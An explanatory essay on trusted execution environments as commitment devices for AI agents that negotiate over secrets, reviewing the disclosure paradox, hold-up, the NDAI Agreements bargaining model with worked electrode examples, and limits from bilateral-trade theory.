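# Trusted hardware as a commitment device for agents that bargain and disclose information

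## Why parties withhold information, and what trusted hardware changes

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a processor-protected virtual machine, designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering what runs inside. Some economists and computer scientists have proposed using TEEs for negotiations between parties who do not trust each other. Each party sends a software agent into the TEE to negotiate over a secret, which is released only if the payment goes through. The central paper on this idea is *NDAI Agreements* by Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), whose title combines "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) with "AI".

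### The disclosure paradox

An inventor has found a cheaper way to make a battery electrode and needs an investor's money to build a plant. The investor will not pay for the process before learning what it is, since it might be worthless or already familiar. So the inventor has to explain it. But an investor who understands the process can use it, or pass it to a battery company it already owns, without paying the inventor. The inventor expects this and keeps the process secret, so nobody builds the plant.

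The economist Kenneth Arrow described this difficulty, now known as the disclosure paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He wrote of information that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then the purchaser has acquired it for free. A buyer who cannot inspect the information may base an offer on the average value of similar information in the past. For the electrode, that offer would suit a process of middling quality. An inventor with a poor process would gladly accept it, but one with an excellent process would probably refuse.

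Arrow also wrote that the paradox would disappear if the seller kept property rights in the use of the information after showing it. He doubted that the law could ever fully protect those rights, because using information productively reveals some of it, employees carry it from one firm to another, and a single piece of information is very hard to define sharply enough to distinguish it from similar information.

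Stephenson and colleagues credit the paradox jointly to Arrow and to Richard Nelson, who published a paper on the economics of basic research in 1959. According to the National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information* (2003), economists have followed both papers in pointing out that an idea is generally worth less to any one buyer than to society as a whole. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson also recalled both papers as being about market failure, where private buying and selling gives a poor result for society. But the buyer's inspection problem is best credited to Arrow.

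Arrow also saw a drawback to solving this problem. Once an invention exists, society benefits most if everyone can use it for free, so from that standpoint it is good that information is hard to own. A device that makes secrets easier to sell gives people more reason to produce them and share them with a paying partner, but it doesn't help those who cannot pay.

### Hold-up

The inventor's predicament is an example of what economists call hold-up. After one party has revealed information, paid or invested, the other takes advantage by refusing to pay or by reopening the terms. The standard examples involve physical investment. *The Hold-up Problem* (Che and Sákovics, 2006) describes hold-up as arising when a trading partner can seize part of the return on an investment made specifically for that relationship. Suppose a supplier builds a factory to make parts that fit only one company's cars.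 Once the factory is built, the car company can demand a lower price because the supplier has no other customer for the parts. A supplier who expects this builds something less specialized, or builds nothing. Much of the damage is therefore invisible, because it consists of what Che and Sákovics call socially desirable investments that nobody makes.

Either side of a deal can be exposed. If the investor pays first, the inventor can hand over a useless recipe or ask for more money. Stephenson and colleagues illustrate the inventor's risk with John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. By their account, Harrison revealed the device and then struggled for decades with officials who kept changing the conditions for the reward. A party that has disclosed information is worse placed than the car-parts supplier, who can at least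 stop deliveries, because it cannot take the information back.

### What makes a commitment credible

The investor's promise to pay is unreliable on its own, because the investor would have to keep it just when breaking it becomes profitable. A commitment device is anything that credibly binds a party to a future action it might later prefer not to take. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is the classic account of how such devices work.

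Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the purchase price exceeds $16,000. Paying $17,000 for the house would now cost the buyer a total of $22,000, more than the house is worth, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or keep the house. This works only if the buyer can't back out and the seller can see that. However, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, which would reopen the price to negotiation.

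The bet helps one party get a better price from the other. The inventor and investor lack the kind of commitment that makes a deal possible at all, which Schelling discusses under the heading of promises. He explains that corporations count being open to lawsuits among their legal privileges because "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A borrower needs that power because nobody lends to someone who cannot be held to the loan. In the essay's starkest case, a kidnapper would like to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will talk. The prisoner is willing to swear silence, but the two may find no way to make the oath binding. An investor who has just heard the electrode recipe is in much the same position as the prisoner, because the investor cannot give the knowledge back or prove that it will go unused.

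Two of Schelling's remedies are relevant here. The first is to divide the exchange into small installments, so that neither side risks more than one at a time. This works better for money than for inventions, because the core of an invention may fit in a sentence. The second is to bargain through an agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, and to let the other party see this. Schelling's example is a messenger sent so far away that new orders can't arrive before the deadline. Negotiating inside a TEE, as proposed, would in effect provide such an agent.

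### Enforcement before, after and during disclosure

Stephenson and colleagues sort the defenses against expropriation (using disclosed information without paying for it) by when they take effect. The earliest is withholding the information, which prevents expropriation and needs no enforcement, but also rules out every deal that requires the information.

It is hard to measure how often inventors hold back, because conversations that never happen leave few records. Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, looked for indirect evidence in corporate venture capital, where established companies invest in start-ups. They studied 1,646 young ventures funded in the 1990s. When intellectual property protection was weak, a corporation was less likely to invest in a venture if the invention targeted the corporation's own industry, but when protection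 was strong, it was more likely to. A company in the same industry is well placed both to understand an invention and to copy it, and Dushnitsky and Shaver conclude that many relationships fail to form because the entrepreneur fears imitation.

This is good evidence, though indirect. *NDAI Agreements* describes the sample as ventures seeking funding, but all of them had already received some. The study therefore shows which investors paired with which ventures, and infers the missing deals from that pattern. It cannot count inventions that were never disclosed. The study's other finding deserves more attention than *NDAI Agreements* gives it. It suggests that strong legal protection does bring inventors and corporations together, in which case a technical substitute would be most useful where that protection is weak.

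Legal protection acts after the disclosure. Patents, non-disclosure agreements and trade secret law all leave the injured party to discover the misuse, gather evidence and prove harm in court. If the investor owns stakes in a dozen battery companies and one of them starts making a similar electrode two years later, the inventor has to show that the idea came from that meeting. Stephenson and colleagues observe that, in principle, the inventor must monitor every use anyone could make of the information. Schlegel and Sun (2025) point out in *Conditional Recall* that a patent also publishes the invention, so competitors can design around it. Tougher enforcement would help some inventors but would also catch innocent firms, as patent trolls (companies whose business is patent lawsuits) already do. Even a simple non-disclosure agreement exposes the investor to legal liability before they know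 whether the idea is any good.

An inventor might reveal only what the process achieves and keep the method secret. Cryptographers can go further and prove that a secret has some property without revealing anything else about it. Stephenson and colleagues see two problems with partial disclosure. First, a buyer who learns only selected facts can be misled even if they are all true. For example, a buyer told only that something lifts 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline might expect an excellent forklift, but an elephant also fits that description. Second, just knowing that something is possible can be very valuable. During the Second World War, news that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have helped rival programs avoid unproductive approaches. The inventor wants the investor to examine the whole invention but keep none of the information if there is no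 deal.

Enforcement during the disclosure aims to remove the need to detect misuse and sue over it. The investor's side inspects the process in a place from which it can carry nothing away. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that this could replace or complement the legal instruments. Complementing them seems more realistic for most secrets, because the hardware protects the secret only during the negotiation. An investor who has bought the electrode process can still leak it to a third company, and the inventor must then rely on patents and contracts.

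### The sealed negotiation

TEEs are already common. Phones use them for fingerprint and face recognition and to guard cryptographic keys, and cloud companies offer them as "confidential computing", as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes. Running a large language model inside one is also practical. Schlegel and Sun cite measurements in which the confidential mode of NVIDIA's Hopper chips slowed such models by no more than 7 percent.

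The inventor needs better evidence than the owner's word that the machine is sealed. Attestation provides it through a statement, signed with a key held by the hardware, that identifies the program running in the TEE. Before sending the secret, the inventor checks the signature and confirms that the program is the one both sides agreed to. In Schelling's terms, attestation makes visible a commitment that the seal makes hard to revoke.

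Bottazzi and Park (2026) point out in *Security awareness in LLM agents* that nobody can selectively erase human memory according to how a negotiation turned out. But when a software agent bargains on someone's behalf, everything it has learned is data that a program can delete. Deletion alone would not reassure the inventor, because whoever runs ordinary software can keep a hidden copy. The TEE is meant to prevent this.

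Schlegel and Sun study this ability to forget in its own right by giving players in standard games a hypothetical pill that wipes chosen memories. In one of their examples, a would-be defector in Moscow offers the KGB a list of American agents. The KGB will not pay for names it has not verified, and has no reason to pay once it has read them. If the KGB could commit to forgetting the list whenever it declined to buy, the defector could safely let the KGB read it before paying.

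For the electrode, the arrangement works roughly as follows. The inventor gives one agent a full description of the process, and the investor gives another agent a budget. A deal program inside the TEE runs both agents. The inventor's agent shows the process to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the program releases the description to the investor and the payment to the inventor at the same time, so neither party has to deliver before the other. If either agent declines, or an agreed time limit passes, the program deletes the session.

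### Where the idea comes from, and the state of the evidence

*NDAI Agreements* opens with an eighteenth-century clockmaker, but it also credits a "major inspiration" from the trading of digital currencies on blockchains. On many blockchains, others can see a trader's order for a short time before it takes effect. Someone who spots a large pending purchase can buy first and resell at the higher price it causes, a practice called front-running. The trader must reveal the order for the market to work, but revealing it lets others profit at the trader's expense. This is the same problem the inventor faces, except that it happens within seconds. Miller's affiliations on the paper include Flashbots, an organization that works on this kind of exploitation.

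The evidence that sealed negotiation would work is still limited to a few theoretical models, the most developed of which is in *NDAI Agreements*, and a few experiments. In one experiment, Bottazzi and Park gave ten language models the inventor's role and varied the information they received about the security of their environment. A failed attestation made all ten disclose less, while a successful one made seven disclose more and three disclose less. The experiment simulated the attestations and did not use a real TEE.

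Researchers know much more about the hardware itself, and much of it is discouraging. They have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs, for instance by timing how a processor uses its memory. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) reject the idea that TEEs have reconciled AI features with private messaging, another use of the technology. Stephenson and colleagues say their "perfect non-disclosure agreement" holds provided that the box is fully secure and the agents inside can judge an invention well enough to price it.

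## Calculating what each side gains from a protected disclosure

Stephenson and colleagues model the inventor's predicament as a game between a seller and a buyer. The seller holds a secret worth ω, a number between 0 and 1 that only the seller knows. The buyer knows only that every value in that range is equally likely. The seller chooses how much of the secret to disclose, and the disclosed part has value ω̂, which can't exceed ω. Each side's outside option is what it gets without a deal. The seller can exploit the secret alone and earn a fraction α0 of its value, while the buyer gets zero.

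If ω = 0.8 and α0 = 0.2, the electrode process is worth 0.8 to an investor who can build a plant, while the inventor working alone could make 0.16 from it. At $10 million per unit, those amounts are $8 million and $1.6 million.

### The game without protection

Once the buyer has seen the disclosed part, it can pay a price P for it or use it without paying.

| | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
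| Buyer invests | P + α0(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ − P |
| Buyer expropriates | α0(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ |

The buyer's payoffs from paying and from expropriating differ only by the price, so the buyer expropriates whenever the price is above zero. The seller then gets only α0(ω − ω̂), the outside option on whatever is still secret, which shrinks as the seller discloses more. A seller who foresees this discloses nothing, so the seller gets 0.16 and the buyer gets 0.

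Suppose the inventor showed half the process anyway, so that ω̂ = 0.4. The inventor's income would fall to 0.08 and the investor would take 0.40. Together they would have 0.48, three times what they have under secrecy. The waste in this model comes from the secrecy that sellers adopt to avoid theft, not from theft itself, because a thief puts the idea to full use. For the electrode, the waste is 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64, the most that any form of protection could recover.

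### Splitting the gain inside the TEE

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the two sides' agents, once inside the TEE, reach the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for two equally skilled bargainers. It picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get if the talks failed. Failure would leave the seller with α0ω̂ from the part it had offered, and the buyer with nothing. Writing u_S and u_B for the two sides' payoffs from that part, the agents maximize

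(u_S − α0ω̂) × u_B, where u_S + u_B = ω̂.

The two factors have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when they are equal. Setting u_S − α0ω̂ = ω̂ − u_S gives u_S = ω̂(1 + α0)/2. The seller's share of the disclosed value is therefore θ = (1 + α0)/2, and the price is θω̂. The seller receives the value of its outside option, α0ω̂, plus half of the remainder, and the buyer receives the other half.

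The seller now has a reason to disclose everything. For each extra unit disclosed, the seller gains θ and loses α0 in outside value, and θ exceeds α0 whenever α0 is below 1. For the electrode, θ is 0.6 and α0 is 0.2.

*NDAI Agreements* combines these steps in Theorem 1. If the agents serve their owners perfectly and the secret is worth no more than the hardware can protect, the unique equilibrium outcome is full disclosure and investment at a price of θω. Both parties strictly prefer this to the outcome without a TEE.

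When a secret is worth more than the value ceiling Φ (the most a secret can be worth without giving the hardware's operators an incentive to steal it), Stephenson and colleagues have the seller disclose only a part worth Φ and keep the rest. If Φ is 0.5, the inventor sells a part of the process worth 0.5 for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The remaining part, worth 0.3, yields another 0.06 through the outside option.

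| Electrode process (ω = 0.8, α0 = 0.2) | Inventor | Investor | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No TEE | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| TEE that can protect all of it | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| TEE that can protect only 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Each side's gain over the first row is (1 − α0)ω̂/2, or 0.32 with full protection and 0.20 with partial protection. The gain is smaller when the inventor can realize more of the value alone. An inventor who could realize 80 percent of it would sell the process for 0.72, but each side would gain only 0.08. Across all possible values of ω, with α0 at 0.2 and full protection, each side gains 0.20 on average. The assumption that all values are equally likely affects only averages like this one, not the price of a particular secret.

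The words "strictly prefer" in the theorem need a small correction, because Stephenson and colleagues allow α0 to equal 1, which describes a seller who needs no help. The price is then the full value of the secret, and neither side gains anything.

### Mutual refusal

The claim of uniqueness has a larger gap. Before any bargaining starts, both parties choose whether to delegate to the TEE, and if either refuses, they play the game without protection. Stephenson and colleagues argue that no deviation from the deal is profitable. That shows the deal is an equilibrium, meaning neither party can do better by changing only its own choice, but it doesn't rule out other equilibria.

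Mutual refusal is also a Nash equilibrium. If the inventor expects the investor to refuse, agreeing to use the TEE achieves nothing, because one refusal is enough to prevent the deal. The same is true for the investor. This equilibrium leaves the inventor with 0.16 and the investor with 0.

That equilibrium is fragile, though. Agreeing never leaves a party worse off than refusing, and it leaves that party better off if the other agrees too. Game theorists call refusal a weakly dominated strategy, and many would discard an equilibrium that relies on one. If such equilibria are excluded, the deal is again the only outcome.

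The repair depends on delegation being free. Stephenson and colleagues include a fixed cost of using the agents and the hardware in an appendix, but Theorem 1 leaves it out. Suppose that preparing to use the TEE costs each side 0.02, whether or not the other side joins. If both join, they end up with 0.46 and 0.30. A party that joins alone loses 0.02, so refusing is strictly better for anyone who expects the other side to refuse, and the dominance argument no longer rules out mutual refusal.

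Taking turns would solve this. Once the inventor has visibly paid for the preparations, the investor gets 0.30 by joining and nothing by refusing, so the investor joins. An inventor who can predict this response will go first. The gain is the same as before, minus the costs, but the parties may need to arrange the order of their moves to get it.

### Whether the outside option affects the price

The price of 0.48 also depends on how the inventor's outside option enters the bargaining. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) examines games in which two players take turns making offers, and distinguishes between ways the talks can fail. In one, an outside event may end the talks after any refusal. If that risk is the main pressure to settle, Nash's formula should use the breakdown payoffs as its starting point. Treating 0.16 as the inventor's breakdown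 payoff gives the 0.48 and 0.32 that Stephenson and colleagues would predict.

In the other case, the talks go on until someone chooses to leave. Two equally patient players would then split the value about equally, at 0.40 each. The inventor could threaten to leave and earn 0.16 alone, but the investor has no reason to believe the threat, because leaving would mean giving up 0.40. An outside option matters here only if it is worth more than the share from bargaining, so the seller's share is the larger of one half and α0.

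Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, complain that economists have often "naively treated" outside options as the payoffs from disagreement. Their experiment tested this conventional approach against one that treats outside options as what an agent gets by walking away, and the walk-away prediction performed well against the conventional one. This is some evidence against the split in *NDAI Agreements*, although a deal program could be written to suit either case. A program that lets an agent exit at any time resembles the walk-away game, while one that might end the session at random is closer to the breakdown game.

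The joint gain is 0.64 either way, but the inventor's part of it falls from 0.32 to 0.24. A seller who can do well alone fares worse. With α0 at 0.6, the walk-away rule gives the seller exactly 60 percent of the value, which it had already, so the buyer gets the whole gain. The same holds for every seller whose α0 is one half or more, so "strictly prefer" is false for them.

### Secrets that don't divide

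The table's row for a TEE that can protect only 0.5 assumes that the inventor can split the process into a piece worth 0.5 to the investor and a piece worth 0.3, and that the first piece reveals nothing about the second. Stephenson and colleagues specify a divisible information good at the outset, and some inventions can be divided this way. For example, a manufacturer might sell the recipe for a coating and withhold the method for applying it quickly.

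If the electrode process can't be disclosed in parts, the inventor must either entrust the full value of 0.8 to hardware that can protect only 0.5, or disclose nothing. Disclosing nothing leaves the inventor with 0.16 and the other side with 0, so each loses the gain of 0.20. For an indivisible secret, the gain from the TEE drops to zero as soon as the secret's value exceeds what the hardware can protect.

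The first piece may also reveal the second. Stephenson and colleagues raise this objection to cryptographic proofs, but not to their own partial disclosure. In this example, even if the investor worked out everything the inventor had kept back, and the inventor lost the remaining 0.06, the sale would still have brought in 0.30, compared with 0.16 for staying silent. The inventor would lose more if the first piece were useless without the rest, because the investor would pay nothing for it.

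### What inventors can earn without a TEE

All these gains assume that, without a TEE, the inventor would disclose nothing and the investor would get nothing. The joint gain is ω minus what the parties would have earned in total without a TEE, so the TEE adds less if they could have done better than this baseline.

*Expropriation and Inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) found that an inventor with little money and no property rights can expect a "sizable share" of an invention's market value by revealing it first and negotiating afterwards. *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) explains the mechanism again. The inventor shows everything to one of two competing firms. That firm could now use the invention for free, but the inventor can still take it to the competitor, which would turn a monopoly into a duopoly (a market with two sellers). The first firm therefore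 pays the inventor not to tell the competitor, which Anton and Yao call the blackmail model.

The threat is believable because the inventor can gain by carrying it out. If the first firm offers less than roughly what one firm would earn in the duopoly, the inventor and the second firm can find a contract that leaves them both better off. The first firm therefore has to offer about that much. The contracts depend on the firms' profits, which a court can observe, so nobody has to prove who told what to whom.

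In the electrode example, suppose the investor would make 0.80 as the only user of the process, and each of two competing users would make 0.25. (These duopoly profits are invented for illustration.) An inventor who reveals the process can now expect about 0.25, which is more than the 0.16 from working alone. The investor keeps the remaining 0.55. Together they already get the full 0.80, so a TEE adds nothing to the total.

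The investor would also refuse to use a TEE, because the sealed deal gives them only 0.32. The inventor might threaten to stay silent unless the investor agrees to the TEE, but this threat isn't credible, because the inventor gets 0.16 by staying silent and 0.25 by revealing without the TEE.

This reverses the conclusion of Theorem 1, but only if the inventor can find a strong competitor to use as a threat. If competition between two users would wipe out their profits, the second firm has nothing to offer, so the blackmail fails. If each would earn less than 0.16, the inventor prefers to keep the secret. In both cases, the original baseline and the full gain of 0.64 apply again.

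Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, study an inventor who publicly discloses some know-how to signal the value of the rest. Two firms are trying to develop the same product, and the know-how raises a firm's chance of success. A firm earns a prize if it alone succeeds, but if both succeed, competition leaves them with nothing. After the disclosure, the firms bid for the remaining know-how with contracts that pay the inventor if the winning bidder earns the prize. If it doesn't, the inventor forfeits a bond, money put at risk in advance.

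The bond makes the sample informative because an inventor with little know-how left to sell is more likely to lose the bond, and so gains less from a contract with a large reward and a large penalty. Let q be a firm's chance of success with all the inventor's know-how, let a be its chance with none of it, and let L be the bond. The inventor's expected payoff is then (q − a)L/a.

Suppose the prize is $10 million, q is 80 percent and a is 40 percent. Being the only firm to get the know-how is then worth $4 million. An inventor with a $1 million bond has to give away enough know-how to raise both firms' chances to 70 percent, which is three-quarters of the possible improvement. Under the winning contract, the firm pays the inventor about $7.3 million if it alone succeeds and keeps the $1 million bond otherwise. The inventor earns $1 million on average, a quarter of what the know-how is worth.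 With a $4 million bond the inventor would earn the full value, and with no money to put at risk the inventor would earn nothing.

Anton and Yao show that an inventor facing a single buyer earns as much as one facing two bidders if the inventor can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. So even a lone investor may pay something for an unprotected idea if the inventor has money to stake and the parties can write a contract based on the profits. The estimate in *NDAI Agreements* is most accurate for inventors without money. In Anton and Yao's model, those inventors disclose everything and earn nothing because they have no other use for their know-how. An inventor who could earn 0.16 alone would stay silent instead, as Stephenson and colleagues assume.

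A TEE could replace the free sample. If agents for both firms could judge the know-how without keeping any of it, two informed bidders would compete for it, and by Anton and Yao's formulas the inventor would collect the full $4 million. Each firm's expected profit would fall from $1.4 million to $0.8 million, because neither would get free know-how any more. The three together would gain $1.8 million, but only the inventor would benefit, so the firms would prefer that inventors keep giving out samples. Theorem 1 doesn't capture this conflict because it assumes a single buyer and an even split of the gain.

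The seller can also sell the secret in stages. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) analyzes a seller who can prove competence to a firm but fears that the firm won't pay afterwards. It shows when the seller should give away part of the information and then sell the rest in small pieces. The seller still captures only part of the value. Adding a third party lets the seller extract the maximum surplus, and a deal program could fill much the same role.

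Gradual selling and partial disclosure in a TEE both require a secret that can be divided. An inventor with a divisible process can use a TEE that protects only part of it, but may also be able to earn more than 0.16 without a TEE by selling the process gradually. If the process can't be divided, the inventor can't sell it gradually, and a TEE that can protect only 0.5 doesn't help either.

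## Checking which bargaining problem is present

Theorem 1 covers parties who fail to trade because the buyer can steal whatever it sees. Deals also fail when someone has to invest before there is a contract, when each side conceals what the deal is worth to it, when the buyer can't tell a good secret from a bad one, or when one side expects trouble after the sale. A TEE helps with only some of these problems, so the inventor and the investor should work out which problem they have before they pay for a sealed negotiation.

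### Theft of disclosed information

The memory-erasing pill that Schlegel and Sun imagine is a useful test. Suppose the investor could study the electrode process and would forget it after declining to buy. If the inventor would now show the process, and the two would agree on a price, then fear of theft was the only obstacle to a deal. A TEE can replace the pill as long as the hardware stays secure and the process is worth no more than the value ceiling. If the talks would fail even with the pill, better hardware won't help.

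### Investment before a contract

The inventor may have spent years on the process before meeting any investor. This exposes the inventor to hold-up, which Grossman and Hart (1986) and Hart and Moore (1988) studied under contracts that can't cover everything that might happen.

Stephenson and colleagues leave this problem out, because in their model chance determines the value of the secret. Suppose instead that the inventor chooses the value ω and producing it costs ω²/2. An inventor who expects to keep a share s of the value will raise ω until the next unit costs as much as the inventor earns from it, which happens at ω = s. That share is 0.2 for an inventor working alone and 0.6 for one who sells through a TEE.

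| | Value of the secret | Cost | Inventor's net gain | Investor's gain | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No TEE | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| TEE, price bargained after the work | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Price rule fixed before the work | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In this example, protection against theft recovers most of the loss because the inventor expects a larger payoff. In the last row, the two agree before the research starts that the investor will pay the full value minus 0.30. The inventor then keeps the whole return on every improvement, and both end up better off than in the row above. But once the secret exists, the investor would rather renegotiate the price from the 0.70 set by the rule to 0.60, so the rule is useful only if neither side can reopen it.

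*Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (Holden and Malani, 2019) uses a case from 1901 to show that courts have trouble enforcing such rules. The Alaska Packers Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 for the season plus two cents per salmon. After it had shipped them to Alaska, they refused to fish for less than $100 plus two cents per salmon. A trial court upheld the higher pay, but an appeals court reversed the decision. It is still unclear why the fishermen refused. They may have sincerely believed that the company's nets were inadequate, but they also seem to have met other fishermen who were making double their wage. Courts would encourage hold-up if they enforced every change of terms, but they would block sensible adjustments if they enforced none. Often the parties can't prove which kind of change they made.

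Holden and Malani propose that the parties commit themselves through smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions automatically on a blockchain. The parties would write rules for any renegotiation, and the program would collect damages from whoever broke them. Ordinary damages clauses are weaker because the parties often renegotiate them after a breach and courts refuse to enforce penalties larger than the actual loss. Holden and Malani concede that governments could ban such contracts and that the rules still require common knowledge, meaning that both parties must know the relevant facts and each must know that the other knows them.

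Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, is more concerned with how the program gets its information. Code can set out every obligation in detail, but it can't determine whether the real-world event that triggers an obligation has happened. Gans models the cost of verifying performance. Let m be one party's cost of checking the other's performance, z the cost of producing hard evidence of performance, and d the sum that changes hands when a challenge succeeds. A contract is feasible only if d exceeds z and the parties' combined benefits exceed their combined costs of performance multiplied by (d − z + m)/(d − z). With d = 10, z = 2 and m = 4, the benefits must be more than 1.5 times the costs of performance. If a shared digital record reduces m to 1, the factor falls to 1.125. Digital records may also raise z, because they are easier to tamper with.

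The two papers are closer than this suggests, because Gans also finds that automatic payments can support arrangements that reduce hold-up. Both have much the same implication for the electrode's inventor. A deal program could lock up the investor's money before the research begins and hold both sides to the rule of value minus 0.30, provided that it can measure the value at the end. The program can make payment depend on a result it can test, but not on effort, because it can't observe whether the inventor ran two hundred furnace trials or twenty, or whether the investor prepared the factory.

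### Private valuations

In *NDAI Agreements*, the investor's agent reads the value of the secret inside the TEE, and both sides already know what fraction of it the inventor could earn alone, so neither has anything left to hide. Real investors and inventors usually have other private information. The process may be worth more to an investor with an idle factory, and the inventor may have a good offer from another company. Neither fact appears in the description of the electrode, and each party would like the other to misjudge its position.

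Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that private information about valuations can by itself prevent worthwhile trades. In their model, a seller owns one indivisible object, and the buyer and seller each know only their own valuation. The valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a range that overlaps the other's. If a bargaining procedure makes honesty an equilibrium, uses no outside money, and leaves neither side expecting to lose by joining, it cannot produce a trade every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

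In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's valuations are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade goes ahead, a buyer with valuation v buys with probability v, the chance that the seller's valuation is lower. The buyer could pretend to have a slightly lower valuation, so to make honesty worthwhile, the buyer's expected gain must rise with v at a rate equal to the probability of buying. If a buyer with valuation 0 gains nothing, a buyer with valuation v must expect to gain v²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must also expect to gain 1/6 on average.

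Honest trading therefore requires expected gains of 1/3, but the trades generate only 1/6. The buyer has the higher valuation half the time, and the average difference is then 1/3. Someone else would have to contribute the missing 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the parties can still get most of the gains. Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a double auction in which the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with valuation v₁ asks for (2/3)v₁ + 1/4 and a buyer with valuation v₂ offers (2/3)v₂ + 1/12, so they trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

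At the electrode's scale of $10 million per unit, a seller who would accept anything above $5 million asks for $5.83 million. A buyer willing to pay $7 million offers $5.5 million. They make no deal and lose a possible gain of $2 million. Across all possible pairs, the auction produces expected gains of 9/64 of a unit, which is 27/32 of the possible 1/6. Only 9 in 16 of the worthwhile trades take place, but the ones that fail are those with the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other voluntary procedure produces larger expected gains in this example.

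### Why a perfect mediator doesn't help

A TEE cannot solve this by letting each side report its true valuation in confidence, because the theorem already allows for such a mediator. Myerson and Satterthwaite analyze procedures in which each party reports its valuation confidentially to a coordinator, who then applies fixed rules. The revelation principle lets them consider only these procedures. Given any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a coordinator could collect honest reports, work out what each party would have done in that game, and carry out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could also have gained by acting differently in the original game, so the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium. A flawless TEE plays the role of this coordinator, so the limit of 27/32 applies to it too.

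A confidential report still affects the price. Suppose the deal program executes a trade whenever the buyer reports a higher valuation than the seller, at the midpoint of the two reports. A buyer who values the process at 0.7 and faces an honest seller can expect to gain about 0.12 by telling the truth and 0.16 by reporting 0.47, because the lower price more than makes up for the lost trades. A loyal agent inside the TEE would therefore send the false report.

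The program could remove the reason to lie by applying the double auction's results directly. It would execute a trade only when the reports differ by at least 1/4, at a price of (v₁ + v₂ + 1/2)/3. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, but only if the program rejects worthwhile deals with a smaller gap and the parties can't revive them afterwards. If they expect a second round of talks outside the TEE, they have a reason to misreport in the first. The hardware can make the program's refusal credible, but it can't prevent those later talks.

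Whoever runs the mediator may want to profit from it. Myerson and Satterthwaite derive the rules that maximize a broker's profit when the parties can trade only through the broker. In the uniform example, trade then happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. Expected gains from trade fall to 1/12, half of the maximum, and the broker takes half of that 1/12.

The theorem has known workarounds. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites results showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, and that two parties can sometimes trade efficiently if an uninformed third party covers any gap between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. A deal program could be that third party only if someone funded it.

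The theorem also doesn't apply when the ranges of valuations don't overlap. If both sides know that the inventor would accept 0.2 and that the investor would pay at least 0.3, they can fix a price of 0.25 without reporting their valuations. Proving a few facts may be enough to separate the ranges. For example, the inventor might prove that no rival has offered more than 0.2.

### When the program can verify private facts

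The theorem assumes that either side can claim any valuation. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies the case where a party can prove its private information and can decide whether to reveal it based on what the other side has committed to do.

Each player in their model submits a device, which is a binding rule for what to disclose and how to act, given the devices that the others submit. The result rests on these assumptions:

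- All players start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of private facts is, and each knows only its own.
- A player can disclose its exact private facts or nothing, and can't disclose anything false.
- Devices bind the players, who submit them simultaneously.
- The players can base their actions on a shared random signal that they all trust.
- The intended outcome is possible, and it gives every player, whatever its private facts, at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it as harshly as they could without revealing their own facts to it.

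Under these conditions, the players can reach any such outcome in equilibrium, including fully efficient ones. The proof constructs a device for each player that checks whether the others have submitted the prescribed devices. If they have, it discloses its player's facts and carries out that player's part of the intended outcome. If one player has submitted something else, the remaining devices share information among themselves, disclose nothing to that player and punish it.

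Nobody gains by submitting a different device. When all the devices match, everyone has disclosed the truth, so the players have the information they need to carry out the plan. A player who deviates faces the harshest punishment without learning the others' information, and by the last assumption is no better off than if they had submitted the matching device. Players don't need a separate reward for honesty, because the plan depends on facts they have proved.

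For two traders, the punishment is refusing to trade. In the uniform example, if the program verifies both valuations and has the two trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's is higher, a buyer with valuation v expects to gain v²/4. That is half of what the buyer had to receive before to report honestly, but it is never negative, so every buyer is willing to take part, and the same is true of sellers. The two sides share the full expected gains from trade of 1/6 without a subsidy.

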